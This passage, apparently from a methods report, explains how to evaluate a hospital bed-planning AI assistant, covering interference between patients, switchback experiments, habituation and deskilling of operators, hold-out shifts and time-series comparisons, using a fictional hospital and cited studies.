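Suppose two patients at Millbrook need the same kind of bed, and one bed will be free in two hours and another in six. Without the assistant, the manager is equally likely to put either patient first, so each waits four hours on average. In a trial that randomises patients, the manager sees the assistant's advice for only one of them and, because of it, puts that patient first. The treated patient waits two hours and the other waits six, so the measured benefit is four hours. But their combined wait is still eight hours, the same as without the assistant.

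This is interference: one case's treatment affects another case's outcome. The trial measures

change for treated patients − change for untreated patients = −2 − (+2) = −4

A trial needs the second change to be zero, so that untreated patients show what would have happened without the assistant. Here they show what happens when another patient is moved ahead of them. If the manager had the assistant's advice for every patient, the patients couldn't all move ahead of one another, and the benefit would disappear. A larger trial, even one with ten thousand such pairs, would only narrow the confidence interval around the same wrong answer.

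*Negative Spillover* (Mann, 2023) lists four conditions for this kind of bias: both groups draw on the same resource, the resource is scarce, the treatment changes how much of it patients use, and its availability affects the outcome. A bed-planning assistant in a full hospital meets all four. Clinicians' attention can also be the scarce resource. In one trial Mann discusses, deaths fell by more than half among intensive-care patients monitored by an additional machine-learning alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The alarms may have helped those patients partly by drawing staff away from other patients.

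If untreated patients do worse than expected, the treatment may be taking resources from them. Before a trial of inducing labour at 39 weeks, investigators expected 3.5 per cent of births in the usual-care group to have serious complications, but 5.4 per cent did. Women in the induction group had spent 45 per cent longer in the labour unit, which may have left staff less time for the usual-care group. Mann does not treat this as proof, and the forecast might have been wrong. A stronger test is to vary the share of patients who get the treatment. If Millbrook's untreated patients wait longer in weeks when the manager sees advice for 80 per cent of patients than in weeks when the share is 20 per cent, the treated patients are probably displacing them.

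Interference can also hide a benefit. Suppose the assistant helps treated patients go home sooner, and their beds go to whoever is next in the queue, treated or not. If both groups then wait an hour less, the trial measures an effect of −1 − (−1) = 0 hours. The trial of doctors' rounds led by Burden and Keniston had this weakness, because a bed freed early by one doctor's patient could have gone to a patient of a doctor in either group. This mattered little because departure times hardly changed.

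Choosing an outcome that reflects the competition between patients can help. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested risk scores in Sweden for dispatchers who had more patients than ambulances, in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. Their primary outcome concerned where the first available ambulance went, so it describes the choice between those patients. An average response time for the treated patients alone would have counted every move up the queue as a gain and left out the delay to others.

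### Keeping the beds separate

The most direct remedy is to randomise groups that don't compete with each other. Millbrook would list which wards can take which patients, then group beds that the same patients compete for into pools. It would assign the assistant to whole pools at random and compare the average wait of everyone in each pool. In the two-patient example, both patients would be in the same pool, their average wait would be four hours with or without the assistant, and the trial would correctly find no benefit. Wang and Baiocchi recommend the same approach for software whose advice increases demand for intensive-care beds, and write that each cluster should function as its own "universe".

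Bed pools inside one hospital are rarely that separate. If medical patients overflow onto surgical wards on bad days, the pools mix when the queue is longest. Whole hospitals are easier to keep separate, but there are few of them to randomise. For a single site, Mann suggests randomising the resource as well as the patients, in the same proportions. This suits vaccination appointments better than beds, because if Millbrook reserved half its beds for each group, a patient could be left waiting while a bed reserved for the other group stood empty.

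Even with separate pools, the size of the measured effect can depend on how much staff time is available. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (2024) shows this for programmes in which participants may have to wait for a limited number of staff. Limited staffing is one reason a promising trial may disappoint at scale. If two discharge coordinators act on the assistant's suggestions for 50 patients in a trial, Millbrook shouldn't expect the same effect when those two coordinators cover 300.

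### Switching the whole hospital on and off

A single hospital can also serve as its own comparison group. In a switchback experiment, evaluators turn the assistant on for everyone during randomly chosen blocks of time and off for everyone during the rest. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) traces the design to agricultural experiments in the 1930s and 1940s. Ride-hailing companies now use it because drivers and passengers in a city all affect one another.

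Competing patients are now under the same arrangement, but consecutive blocks still affect each other. If the assistant shortens Monday's queue, Tuesday starts with fewer people waiting, even if the assistant is off by then. This is carry-over. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that it lasts for a fixed number of periods, m. The outcome in a period then depends on whether the assistant was on in that period and in the m periods before it. With m = 2, the effect of permanent adoption in period t is

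Yₜ(on, on, on) − Yₜ(off, off, off)

and the estimand is the average of this difference over the periods. Only a period that follows two others with the same setting reveals either half of it. The periods just after a switch are a washout: the hospital carries on as normal, but the analysis leaves them out.

The best schedule that Bojinov and colleagues found for 12 periods and m = 2 is to toss a fair coin before periods 1, 5, 7 and 9, and keep each result until the next toss. In this made-up example, each period is a shift at Millbrook, and patients wait 360 minutes if the assistant has been off for the current shift and the two before it. Each of those three shifts with the assistant on cuts the wait by 20 minutes, so using it permanently would cut the wait by 60 minutes. The tosses come up on, off, off and on.

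| Shifts | Assistant | Average wait on each shift (minutes) | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | On | 340, 320 | No |
| 3 and 4 | On | 300, 300 | Yes |
| 5 and 6 | Off | 320, 340 | No |
| 7 and 8 | Off | 360, 360 | Yes |
| 9 and 10 | On | 340, 320 | No |
| 11 and 12 | On | 300, 300 | Yes |

Across all 12 shifts, the average wait is 315 minutes with the assistant on and 345 with it off, an apparent saving of 30 minutes. The counted shifts alone average 300 and 360 minutes, which gives the true saving of 60. Real waits also vary for other reasons, and four coin tosses are far too few to average out that variation. There is also a one-in-eight chance that all four tosses come up the same, which would leave no shifts in the other condition for comparison.

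Longer blocks waste fewer shifts but leave fewer independent coin tosses. If Millbrook tossed a coin before every shift, only about a quarter of shifts would follow two others with the same setting. With very long blocks, a change in the weather could coincide with a change in the assistant. In simulations with 120 periods and m = 2, tossing before every period gave an expected squared error 28 to 32 per cent larger than the recommended schedule, while blocks of three periods gave one only 1 to 2 per cent larger. Two-shift blocks have another advantage for Millbrook, because each contains one day shift and one night shift.

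The hospital also has to guess how long carry-over lasts, and it is safer to guess too long. In a case where carry-over lasted two periods, Bojinov and colleagues found that assuming three raised the variance of the estimate by half, but the estimate was still right on average. When they assumed one period, an effect of 3 units was estimated as 2. They offer a way to test the guess by comparing estimates based on different assumptions, but suggest an experiment more than 100 times as long as the carry-over. If carry-over at Millbrook lasted a day, the experiment would take over three months. Carry-over might last much longer in winter, when the queue may not clear for weeks, or after a patient goes to the wrong ward and so stays longer.

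A switchback reduces statistical power. In 120 shifts, Millbrook would place about 2,400 emergency patients, but only 58 coin tosses would determine the schedule. In one simulated run of 120 periods, Bojinov and colleagues estimated an effect of 1.35 when the true effect was 3, and the estimate was far from statistically significant.

Running the experiment at several hospitals would add random assignments. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) proposes choosing each period's assignments so that treated and untreated sites have had similar outcomes so far. This method assumes that the sites don't affect one another, which would be doubtful for neighbouring hospitals that divert ambulances to each other. Past experiments can also guide the schedule. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) uses a ride-sharing platform's earlier tests to estimate how quickly effects build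 up, then tests candidate schedules on synthetic experiments.

All this assumes that future settings don't affect present outcomes, which can easily be untrue in a hospital. A patient who starts waiting on shift 4 may get a bed on shift 5, after the assistant has been switched off. Millbrook could avoid the problem by adding up the hours patients spend waiting during each shift, instead of assigning a patient's whole wait to the shift on which it began. It should also hide the schedule from managers, who might otherwise hurry to clear the queue before they lose the assistant.

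### An on-off trial in five NHS trusts

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design in the LungIMPACT trial, described in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. They tested AI that reorders a hospital queue by flagging abnormal chest X-rays for radiologists to read first, and randomly turned prioritisation on or off each day. The trial included 93,326 X-rays at five NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. According to the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, radiologists would still have the AI's findings when reviewing images on "off" days, so the trial measured the effect of prioritisation rather than of the AI as a whole.

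University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the median time to a radiologist's report was 34 hours with prioritisation and 47 hours without. The median time to a CT scan, the more detailed scan that follows, was 53 days in both groups. Among the 558 patients diagnosed with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 days without, which was not a significant difference.

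The 13-hour gain may be exaggerated. Reports typically took more than a day, so X-rays from "on" and "off" days were probably in the same queue. A flagged image from an "on" Tuesday could have overtaken one from an "off" Monday, making the "off" group slower, as with the two patients at Millbrook. The lack of improvement in time to CT is more convincing, because queue-jumping would have tended to create an apparent gain there too. A bed-planning trial with one-day blocks would have the same problem whenever patients wait overnight.

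### Why the gain depends on how full the hospital is

Suppose four patients are waiting for Millbrook's only isolation room, and the current occupant leaves an hour early. If each patient's stay is unchanged, all four get the room an hour sooner, which saves four hours of waiting in total. Anyone who joins before the queue clears also waits an hour less. If nobody is waiting or about to arrive, the early departure saves no waiting time.

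Queueing theory gives the average. For one room with random arrivals and random lengths of stay,

average wait = average stay × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of time the room is occupied. As ρ approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table shows what happens if an assistant cuts the average stay from 3 hours to 2 hours 50 minutes while arrivals stay the same.

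| Share of time occupied at first | Average wait before (hours) | Average wait after (hours) | Saving (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 12.0 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 27.0 | 16.1 | 10.9 |

The same ten minutes is worth nearly 14 times as much in the busiest case as in the quietest. A pool of 300 beds has much shorter waits than one room at the same occupancy, but its waits also climb steeply as the last beds fill. A trial in a quiet June could therefore badly underestimate how much the assistant would help in a busy January.

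*Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of theory to get more information from an experiment. It models a queue with one server, where each new customer sees the price and the length of the queue, then decides whether to join. The experiment is meant to show how a small price change affects the number of customers served. A higher price deters some customers directly, but it also shortens the queue, which attracts others later.

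Their method randomises the price for each customer, which would normally cause interference. However, two customers who meet a queue of the same length can be compared fairly, even though earlier customers' prices helped to determine that length. The experiment measures the direct effect at each queue length, and the model supplies the rest:

change in customers served per hour = μπ₀ × sum over k of [(λₖ′ ÷ λₖ) × share of time the queue is longer than k]

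Here μ is the number of customers the server can handle per hour, π₀ is the share of time the server is idle, and λₖ′ ÷ λₖ is the proportional change in the rate of joining when k people are already there. If the server is never idle, π₀ is zero and attracting more customers achieves nothing.

Suppose a walk-in clinic has one doctor, and patients are half as likely to join when one person is already there, a third as likely when there are two, and so on, a pattern that Li and colleagues also use. A new sign makes every patient 10 per cent more likely to join at any given queue length. Randomising which patients see the sign would show that 10 per cent effect. If everyone saw it, the model predicts that the clinic would treat 7.5 per cent more patients if the doctor had been busy 39 per cent of the time, but less than 3 per cent more if the doctor had been busy 86 per cent of the time. Bringing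 in more patients therefore helps least when the clinic is busy, which is when freeing a room helps most.

Li and colleagues prove that, in a stable system, their estimator is at least as precise in large samples as the standard comparison of "on" and "off" periods. They also simulated four weeks of a queue using arrival rates from an emergency department's 2004 records. Randomising each customer and applying the model within six-hour windows gave the smallest error of the methods they tried. The standard analysis did relatively well with one-day blocks, because arrivals varied more within a day than between days.

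A hospital can't use the formula unchanged, because the formula assumes that customers wait in one queue in order of arrival and that the treatment changes who joins, not how fast the server works. A bed-planning assistant may change the order of the queue and when beds come free. Millbrook would need to model its own wards and show that the model was realistic, whereas a switchback mainly needs a good guess about carry-over.

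### When randomising individual cases is still sound

Per-case randomisation works well when cases rarely compete for scarce resources. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, the Copenhagen trial of alerts for dispatchers, randomised only about 11 calls a day, so an alert on one call was unlikely to affect whether a dispatcher recognised an arrest on another. Ambulance arrival times would have been a riskier outcome to measure, because false alarms can tie up ambulances that other callers need.

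An ordinary randomised test can also be good enough when the only question is whether to adopt a tool. In *When Does Interference Matter?*, Johari, Li and colleagues (2024) modelled an online marketplace where customers compete for a limited number of listings, such as holiday homes. If a change pushes booking rates in the same direction however many listings are free, a test that randomises customers keeps its intended rate of false positives. It is also better at detecting a real effect than a test that corrects for interference, because the correction adds so much random error. The ordinary test overstates the size of the effect but gets its direction right.

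That reassurance doesn't apply to queue-jumping. In the marketplace model, if a change always pushes bookings the same way and has no overall effect, it must leave every customer's behaviour unchanged, so the two groups look alike. In the two-patient example, the groups differ by four hours even though the overall effect is zero. Johari and colleagues also found that the ordinary test can fail badly when a change raises bookings at quiet times and lowers them at busy ones. An assistant might have this kind of mixed effect if it finds better beds when there are plenty but distracts the manager when there are few.

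Millbrook could still randomise patients to learn how often the assistant changes a manager's decision, because it would be counting choices rather than waits. But to decide whether to buy the software, it needs to know whether the saving reaches 30 minutes. Johari and colleagues agree that correcting for interference is essential when weighing the size of a benefit against its cost.

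## Does the benefit last as operators get used to the assistant?

On the first shift with an assistant, a bed manager may study every suggestion. After 200 shifts, the manager might approve suggestions without checking them, dismiss them unread, or have a good sense of when to trust them. The assistant's effect on patients can therefore change even if the software doesn't. A switchback experiment allows for carry-over that lasts a few shifts, but habits and skills that take months to change would affect its "on" and "off" blocks alike.

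Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that help distinguish these possibilities. Each compares managers who differ in their past use of the assistant, in whether they have it now, or in both. In this made-up example for Millbrook, the outcome is the share of patients who reach a suitable bed within four hours.

| Manager's past use | Without the assistant now | With the assistant now |
|---|---|---|
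| Never | 70% | 74% |
| Always | 65% | 68% |

If Yₜ(past, now) is the average outcome at time t, the four effects are:

| Effect | Comparison | Definition | Millbrook (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, τₜ | Always assisted against never assisted | Yₜ(always, on) − Yₜ(never, off) | 68 − 70 = −2 |
| Immediate, δₜ | First use against never assisted | Yₜ(never, on) − Yₜ(never, off) | 74 − 70 = +4 |
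| Habituation, Δₜ | Long use against first use | Yₜ(always, on) − Yₜ(never, on) | 68 − 74 = −6 |
| Skilling, λₜ | Assistant withdrawn after long use against never assisted | Yₜ(always, off) − Yₜ(never, off) | 65 − 70 = −5 |

The global effect equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because Yₜ(never, on) cancels when the two are added. At Millbrook, the immediate effect is a gain of 4 percentage points and the habituation effect is −6 points, so the global effect is a loss of 2 points. A trial that ended after the first few shifts would have supported buying the software.

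Switching the assistant off for experienced managers would also be misleading. Their results would fall from 68 to 65 per cent, so the assistant would seem to add 3 percentage points, although the hospital would have done better never to install it. This comparison measures the global effect minus the skilling effect, −2 − (−5) = +3, so the assistant looks more valuable the more skill managers lose.

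### When the benefit fades or grows

If the assistant does harm at first but the habituation effect is positive, managers are probably still learning to use it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest a simpler screen, or realistic practice sessions before anyone uses the assistant on real cases. If the assistant helps at first but the habituation effect is negative, they suggest regular refresher training, or showing suggestions only where managers are most likely to find them useful. They also recommend interviewing managers, because the habituation effect can be negative both when managers follow every suggestion and when they ignore them all.

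If Millbrook's managers had kept their own skills, ignoring every suggestion should return their results to the unaided level of 70 per cent. Results of 68 per cent suggest that they rely too much on the assistant or have lost skill.

Over-reliance could turn a benefit into a loss. Suppose that at first the suggestions change 10 per cent of managers' decisions, and each change raises the patient's chance of reaching a suitable bed in time by 40 percentage points on average, a gain of 4 points across all decisions. Later the suggestions change 20 per cent of decisions, but each change lowers that chance by 10 points on average, an overall loss of 2 points, because managers now follow suggestions in cases where their own choice was better.

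The global effect can also change because conditions do. Wang and Baiocchi separate the two causes:

τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ

Suppose the global effect falls from +4 points in the first month to −2 in the sixth, and managers who first use the assistant in the sixth month gain 1 point. Changed conditions, such as a fuller hospital, then account for 3 points of the fall, and habituation accounts for the other 3.

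### Why randomising each decision can mislead

If a trial randomizes whether the manager sees a suggestion for each patient, every manager soon has experience of deciding both with and without suggestions. The trial then compares assisted and unaided decisions by people who are partly used to the assistant, whereas the hospital wants to compare managers who always have the assistant with managers who never do.

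Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting error for three simple models of behaviour, in which each decision has one right and one wrong option. In the first, over-reliance grows, and operators agree with the advice more often whether or not it is right. If the advice is right with probability μ and operators agree with it with probability q, then

chance of a correct decision = qμ + (1 − q)(1 − μ) = (1 − μ) + q(2μ − 1)

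With advice that is right 80 per cent of the time, a rise of 10 points in agreement therefore improves accuracy by 6 points.

In the second model, alert fatigue, each wrong suggestion makes operators less likely to agree with later ones. In the third, calibrated reliance, operators learn to agree more with right advice and less with wrong advice. The table applies the models to a long trial with made-up settings. The advice is right 80 per cent of the time, first use raises agreement by 10 points, and β, the strength of the later change in behaviour, is 20 points.

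| Change in behaviour | True gain in accuracy if every decision is assisted (points) | Gain measured if half are assisted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Growing over-reliance | 18 | 12 |
| Alert fatigue | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Calibrated reliance | 26 | 16 |

For growing over-reliance, the long-run error is

−(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × β = −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.06

where p is the share of decisions with assistance. The trial misses 6 of the 18 points because its operators have had only half the exposure they would have after full adoption. With alert fatigue it errs the other way, since operators who see half as many wrong suggestions tire of them less.

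Over-reliance improves accuracy in this model because the advice is usually right and operators can't tell when it is wrong. A bed manager who has just heard that a ward is short of nurses can spot a wrong suggestion, so deferring could make their decisions less accurate. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a trial of this kind gives a conservative estimate of the benefit.

All three models also assume that operators' unaided performance stays the same. If the assistant erodes their skill, the unaided decisions in the trial get worse, so the trial overstates the assistant's benefit.

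### Staggered starts and staggered withdrawals

A standard stepped wedge staggers only the start of assistance. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" that also staggers its withdrawal. Some operators have the assistant throughout, and others never have it. A four-month trial has eight schedules, one for each of Millbrook's eight bed managers.

| Schedule | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
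|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assisted | On | On | On | On |
| Withdrawn in month 4 | On | On | On | Off |
| Withdrawn in month 3 | On | On | Off | Off |
| Withdrawn in month 2 | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Starts in month 2 | Off | On | On | On |
| Starts in month 3 | Off | Off | On | On |
| Starts in month 4 | Off | Off | Off | On |
| Never assisted | Off | Off | Off | Off |

In month 3, two managers have had the assistant throughout and two have never had it. The difference between these pairs estimates the global effect. Comparing the manager who starts that month with the two who have never had the assistant shows the immediate effect, and comparing the same manager with the two who have always had it shows the habituation effect. The manager who has just lost the assistant shows the skilling effect.

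The double wedge is less precise than an ordinary trial. A trial that kept half the managers assisted and half unaided would use all eight to estimate the global effect every month, while the double wedge uses six in month 2, four in month 3 and two in month 4. A double wedge with T periods has 2T schedules, so it needs at least 2T operators, and Millbrook would learn almost nothing from one manager per schedule. Managers in the same hospital also compete for the same beds, so a sound version would assign whole hospitals to schedules and would need a great many hospitals.

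Wang and Baiocchi simulated the trade-off between bias and random error. When over-reliance eventually raised agreement by 20 points, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising decisions only with more than about 175 operators. When over-reliance raised agreement by 5 points, the double wedge needed more than about 3,700 operators to be more accurate. Under alert fatigue, randomising decisions was almost always more accurate. But randomising decisions can't separate the other three effects without strong assumptions about how behaviour changes. The double wedge therefore makes most sense for a large health service that has reason to expect behaviour to change.

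Few evaluators have looked for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026, and found that 51 (19 per cent) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the assistance was withdrawn. The count is approximate because an AI tool searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data, which one researcher then checked. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases. The median number of decisions per operator was 28, which a Millbrook manager would make in a shift and a half.

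### Do operators lose their own skill?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off at random by date as part of a trial. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

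| Colonoscopies | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In the table, as in the Millbrook example, AI seems to add 2.9 points after its introduction, yet detection with AI is 3.1 points lower than detection before its introduction. Neither of these two differences is statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials of such tools may have exaggerated the benefit by comparing AI with unaided doctors whom AI had already made less attentive. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before.

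The study did not randomly assign patients to the before and after groups, and much else changed that winter. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the study has no data on how long they took, which Zhou considers an important omission. Zhou also says it is unclear whether the trial had randomised all the patients in the later "AI off" group.

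Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, perhaps because those rates had been high partly by luck. The average number of adenomas found per patient did not fall significantly. The drop in detection remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, and it is large enough to take seriously, but the study can't show that AI caused it.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

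| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after using AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. So a modest loss is possible, but one as large as the 31 per cent fall in adjusted odds in Poland looks unlikely. The result for the inexperienced doctors is less reassuring, because they had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

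The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result would reflect a habit of waiting for the marker more than a lasting loss of ability. That habit would still matter to a hospital, because software usually fails during regular use.

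The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a third study, by Okumura and others, which followed one centre for three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the research team included people who had developed the AI system, and doctors can improve over three years for many reasons.

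Randomised evidence on skill comes from people with much less at stake. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for fraction problems, then removed it without warning. Those participants solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had never had the assistant.

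That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass that test by asking the AI. A second experiment excluded people based on an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. This is a clean estimate of how using the AI affects unaided skill, but only after about ten minutes of use by people with no professional reason to persist. Participants who mainly asked for answers did worse afterwards than those who asked for hints, but they chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

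The evidence on planning software is mostly testimony. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes staff who used an AI tool to plan radiotherapy and felt their planning and checking skills fade. One participant asked, "what happens when the AI fails and we've forgotten how to think?" Another pointed out that they were now 15 per cent faster. Both could be right, and only a test of unaided planning would show how much skill the staff had lost.

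### Keeping a comparison after adoption

Some industries already require practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes US rules that require nuclear reactor operators to work at least five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before resuming duty. Operators also take an annual test. Tracking practice is harder than recommending it, however. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but a government audit three years later found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

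Gan and Gan also use a theoretical model to show why a good tool needs this attention most. In their numerical example, a better automated checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while it works. But the organisation then stops paying for practice, and when the checker first fails, staff catch 21.5 per cent of errors instead of 75.0 per cent. These figures illustrate an incentive and were not measured in a real workplace.

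The most useful safeguard for a hospital is to do some work without the assistant and measure the results. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice with AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Millbrook could switch the assistant off on a randomly chosen tenth of shifts, about 73 a year. Under the assumptions used for the earlier sample sizes, a year of this would give the hospital a good chance of detecting an average difference of 1.5 hours in how long patients spend in the emergency department, but not a difference of 30 minutes.

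The ethical objection is that a hospital that believes the assistant helps would knowingly give some patients worse service. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses the same problem for risk scores, where a hold-out set is a group of patients whose doctors don't see the score. Better predictions for everyone else may not justify withholding the score, especially without consent, and the risk to each patient must be acceptable.

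*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that developers should still consider hold-outs, because there is often no good alternative when updating a model. Suppose Millbrook's software predicts long waits for certain patients, so managers place them first and they wait only briefly. If developers retrain the software on those records, it may predict short waits for such patients and stop flagging them. Including records from unaided shifts in the retraining would correct the error.

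The objection is strongest when a tool has been shown to prevent serious harm, and much weaker for a bed-planning assistant whose benefit is still uncertain and may be fading. If the assistant saves each patient 30 minutes, about 1,460 patients would lose that half hour if it were switched off on 73 shifts. Choosing the shifts at random would spread the loss fairly. Managers could turn the assistant back on if safety required it, and the shift would still count as "off" in the analysis. Unaided shifts are also easier to keep if they are on the rota from the start, since METR found that developers who had come to rely on AI often refused to work without it.

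Using experienced users' unaided shifts as the baseline has the flaw described earlier, because any skill they have lost makes the assistant look better. Millbrook would therefore need to record unaided performance before adoption and check whether results on "off" shifts fall below that level. Comparison with a similar hospital that has not yet adopted the assistant would help show whether a decline has some other cause. Millbrook should also record each manager's past use and every change to the software, because the four effects are defined on the assumption that the software stays the same.

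A simulator could test for bad habits without affecting patients. Twice a year, managers could allocate beds in invented cases, some with deliberately poor suggestions. If they accept more of both the good and the poor suggestions than before, they are probably relying on the software too much. If they accept fewer of both, they may have stopped paying attention to it. Ideally, they would accept more of the good suggestions and fewer of the poor ones. A few cases with no suggestions would show whether the managers can still do the job when the software is down.

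## How can benefit be estimated when no one was randomised?

Hospitals often switch on a new assistant everywhere at once and ask only later whether it helped. By then it is too late to randomise, so an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the assistant, using data from the hospital's own past, from other hospitals, or both.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

A before-and-after comparison subtracts the average outcome before a change from the average after it. Many published results on hospital command centres use this method. Staff in these centres manage a whole hospital's beds and transfers from one room, using live displays and alerts. Grosman-Rimon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems*, report that after Jefferson Hospital in the US opened a command centre, the time to assign a bed fell from 153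 to 105 minutes. At Johns Hopkins, boarding fell from 9.7 to 6.3 hours. The review comes from Humber River Health in Toronto, which runs its own command centre. The command centres may have caused these gains, but the comparison can't rule out other causes.

Suppose Millbrook switches on its assistant in March, then compares waits in January and February with those in May and June. Waits may already have been falling for a year, and winter has ended. The hospital may have hired more porters in April. Ward clerks may also have started recording a patient's arrival when the porter sets off, which shortens the recorded wait without getting anyone to a bed sooner. With this comparison, Millbrook would attribute the effects of all these changes to the assistant.

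The date of adoption can also bias the result, because hospitals tend to buy help after a bad spell. A very bad month is usually partly bad luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat itself. If waits have no long-term trend, then

expected wait next month = long-run average + r × (this month's wait − long-run average)

where r is the correlation between one month's wait and the next. If Millbrook's waits average 6 hours, reach 8 in the month it decides to buy, and have a correlation of 0.4, the expected wait next month is 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 hours. Waits would fall by 1.2 hours even if the software never arrived. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A longer baseline reduces the problem, as does leaving out the months that prompted the purchase.

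### Projecting the earlier trend

An interrupted time series estimates a trend from many measurements taken before a change, projects that trend forward, and measures how far later outcomes depart from it. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) illustrates the method with 59 months of hospital admissions around Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. Admissions for acute heart problems fell 11 per cent below the earlier trend.

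The standard equation is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

In this made-up example, Millbrook switches on the assistant in month 12.

| Term | Meaning | Millbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Yₜ | Average wait in month t | Varies |
| T | Months since the study began | Varies |
| T₀ | Month in which the assistant starts | 12 |
| Xₜ | 0 before the assistant starts, 1 afterwards | 0 or 1 |
| β₀ | Wait at the start of the study | 8 hours |
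| β₁ | Monthly change under the earlier trend | −0.1 hours |
| β₂ | Immediate change when the assistant starts | −0.5 hours |
| β₃ | Further change in the monthly trend | −0.05 hours |

By month 18, the earlier trend alone would have brought the wait down to 8 − (0.1 × 18) = 6.2 hours. The assistant takes off another 0.5 hours at once and 0.05 hours in each of the next six months, so its effect in month 18 is −0.8 hours and patients wait 5.4 hours. A before-and-after comparison of month 11 (6.9 hours) with month 18 would show a fall of 1.5 hours, nearly twice the assistant's effect.

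The bracket (T − T₀) changes what β₂ means. The original tutorial printed the last term as β₃TXₜ, and the *Corrigendum* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2020) fixed this. Both versions fit the same line to the data, but in the original β₂ is the effect projected back to month 0. For Millbrook it would be +0.1 hours, and a reader who mistook it for the immediate effect would conclude that the assistant lengthened waits at first.

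The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. An evaluator can plot the earlier data to see whether a straight line fits, and add terms for the time of year. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also recommend checking for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, because it can make the confidence interval too narrow. They advise deciding beforehand whether to expect a sudden change, a gradual one or both, because someone who tries every shape after seeing the data will probably find one that fits by chance.

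None of these checks rules out another event in the same month. If the porters also started in month 12, β₂ includes their effect. An outcome that porters would affect but the assistant wouldn't, such as how long patients wait to go for a scan, could reveal the problem. Another check is to look at a hospital that didn't adopt the assistant.

### Comparing with a hospital that did not adopt

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at a non-adopter from the change at an adopter:

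effect = (adopter after − adopter before) − (non-adopter after − non-adopter before)

Suppose waits at Oakfield, another fictional hospital, fall from 6.0 to 5.3 hours while Millbrook's fall from 6.9 to 5.4.

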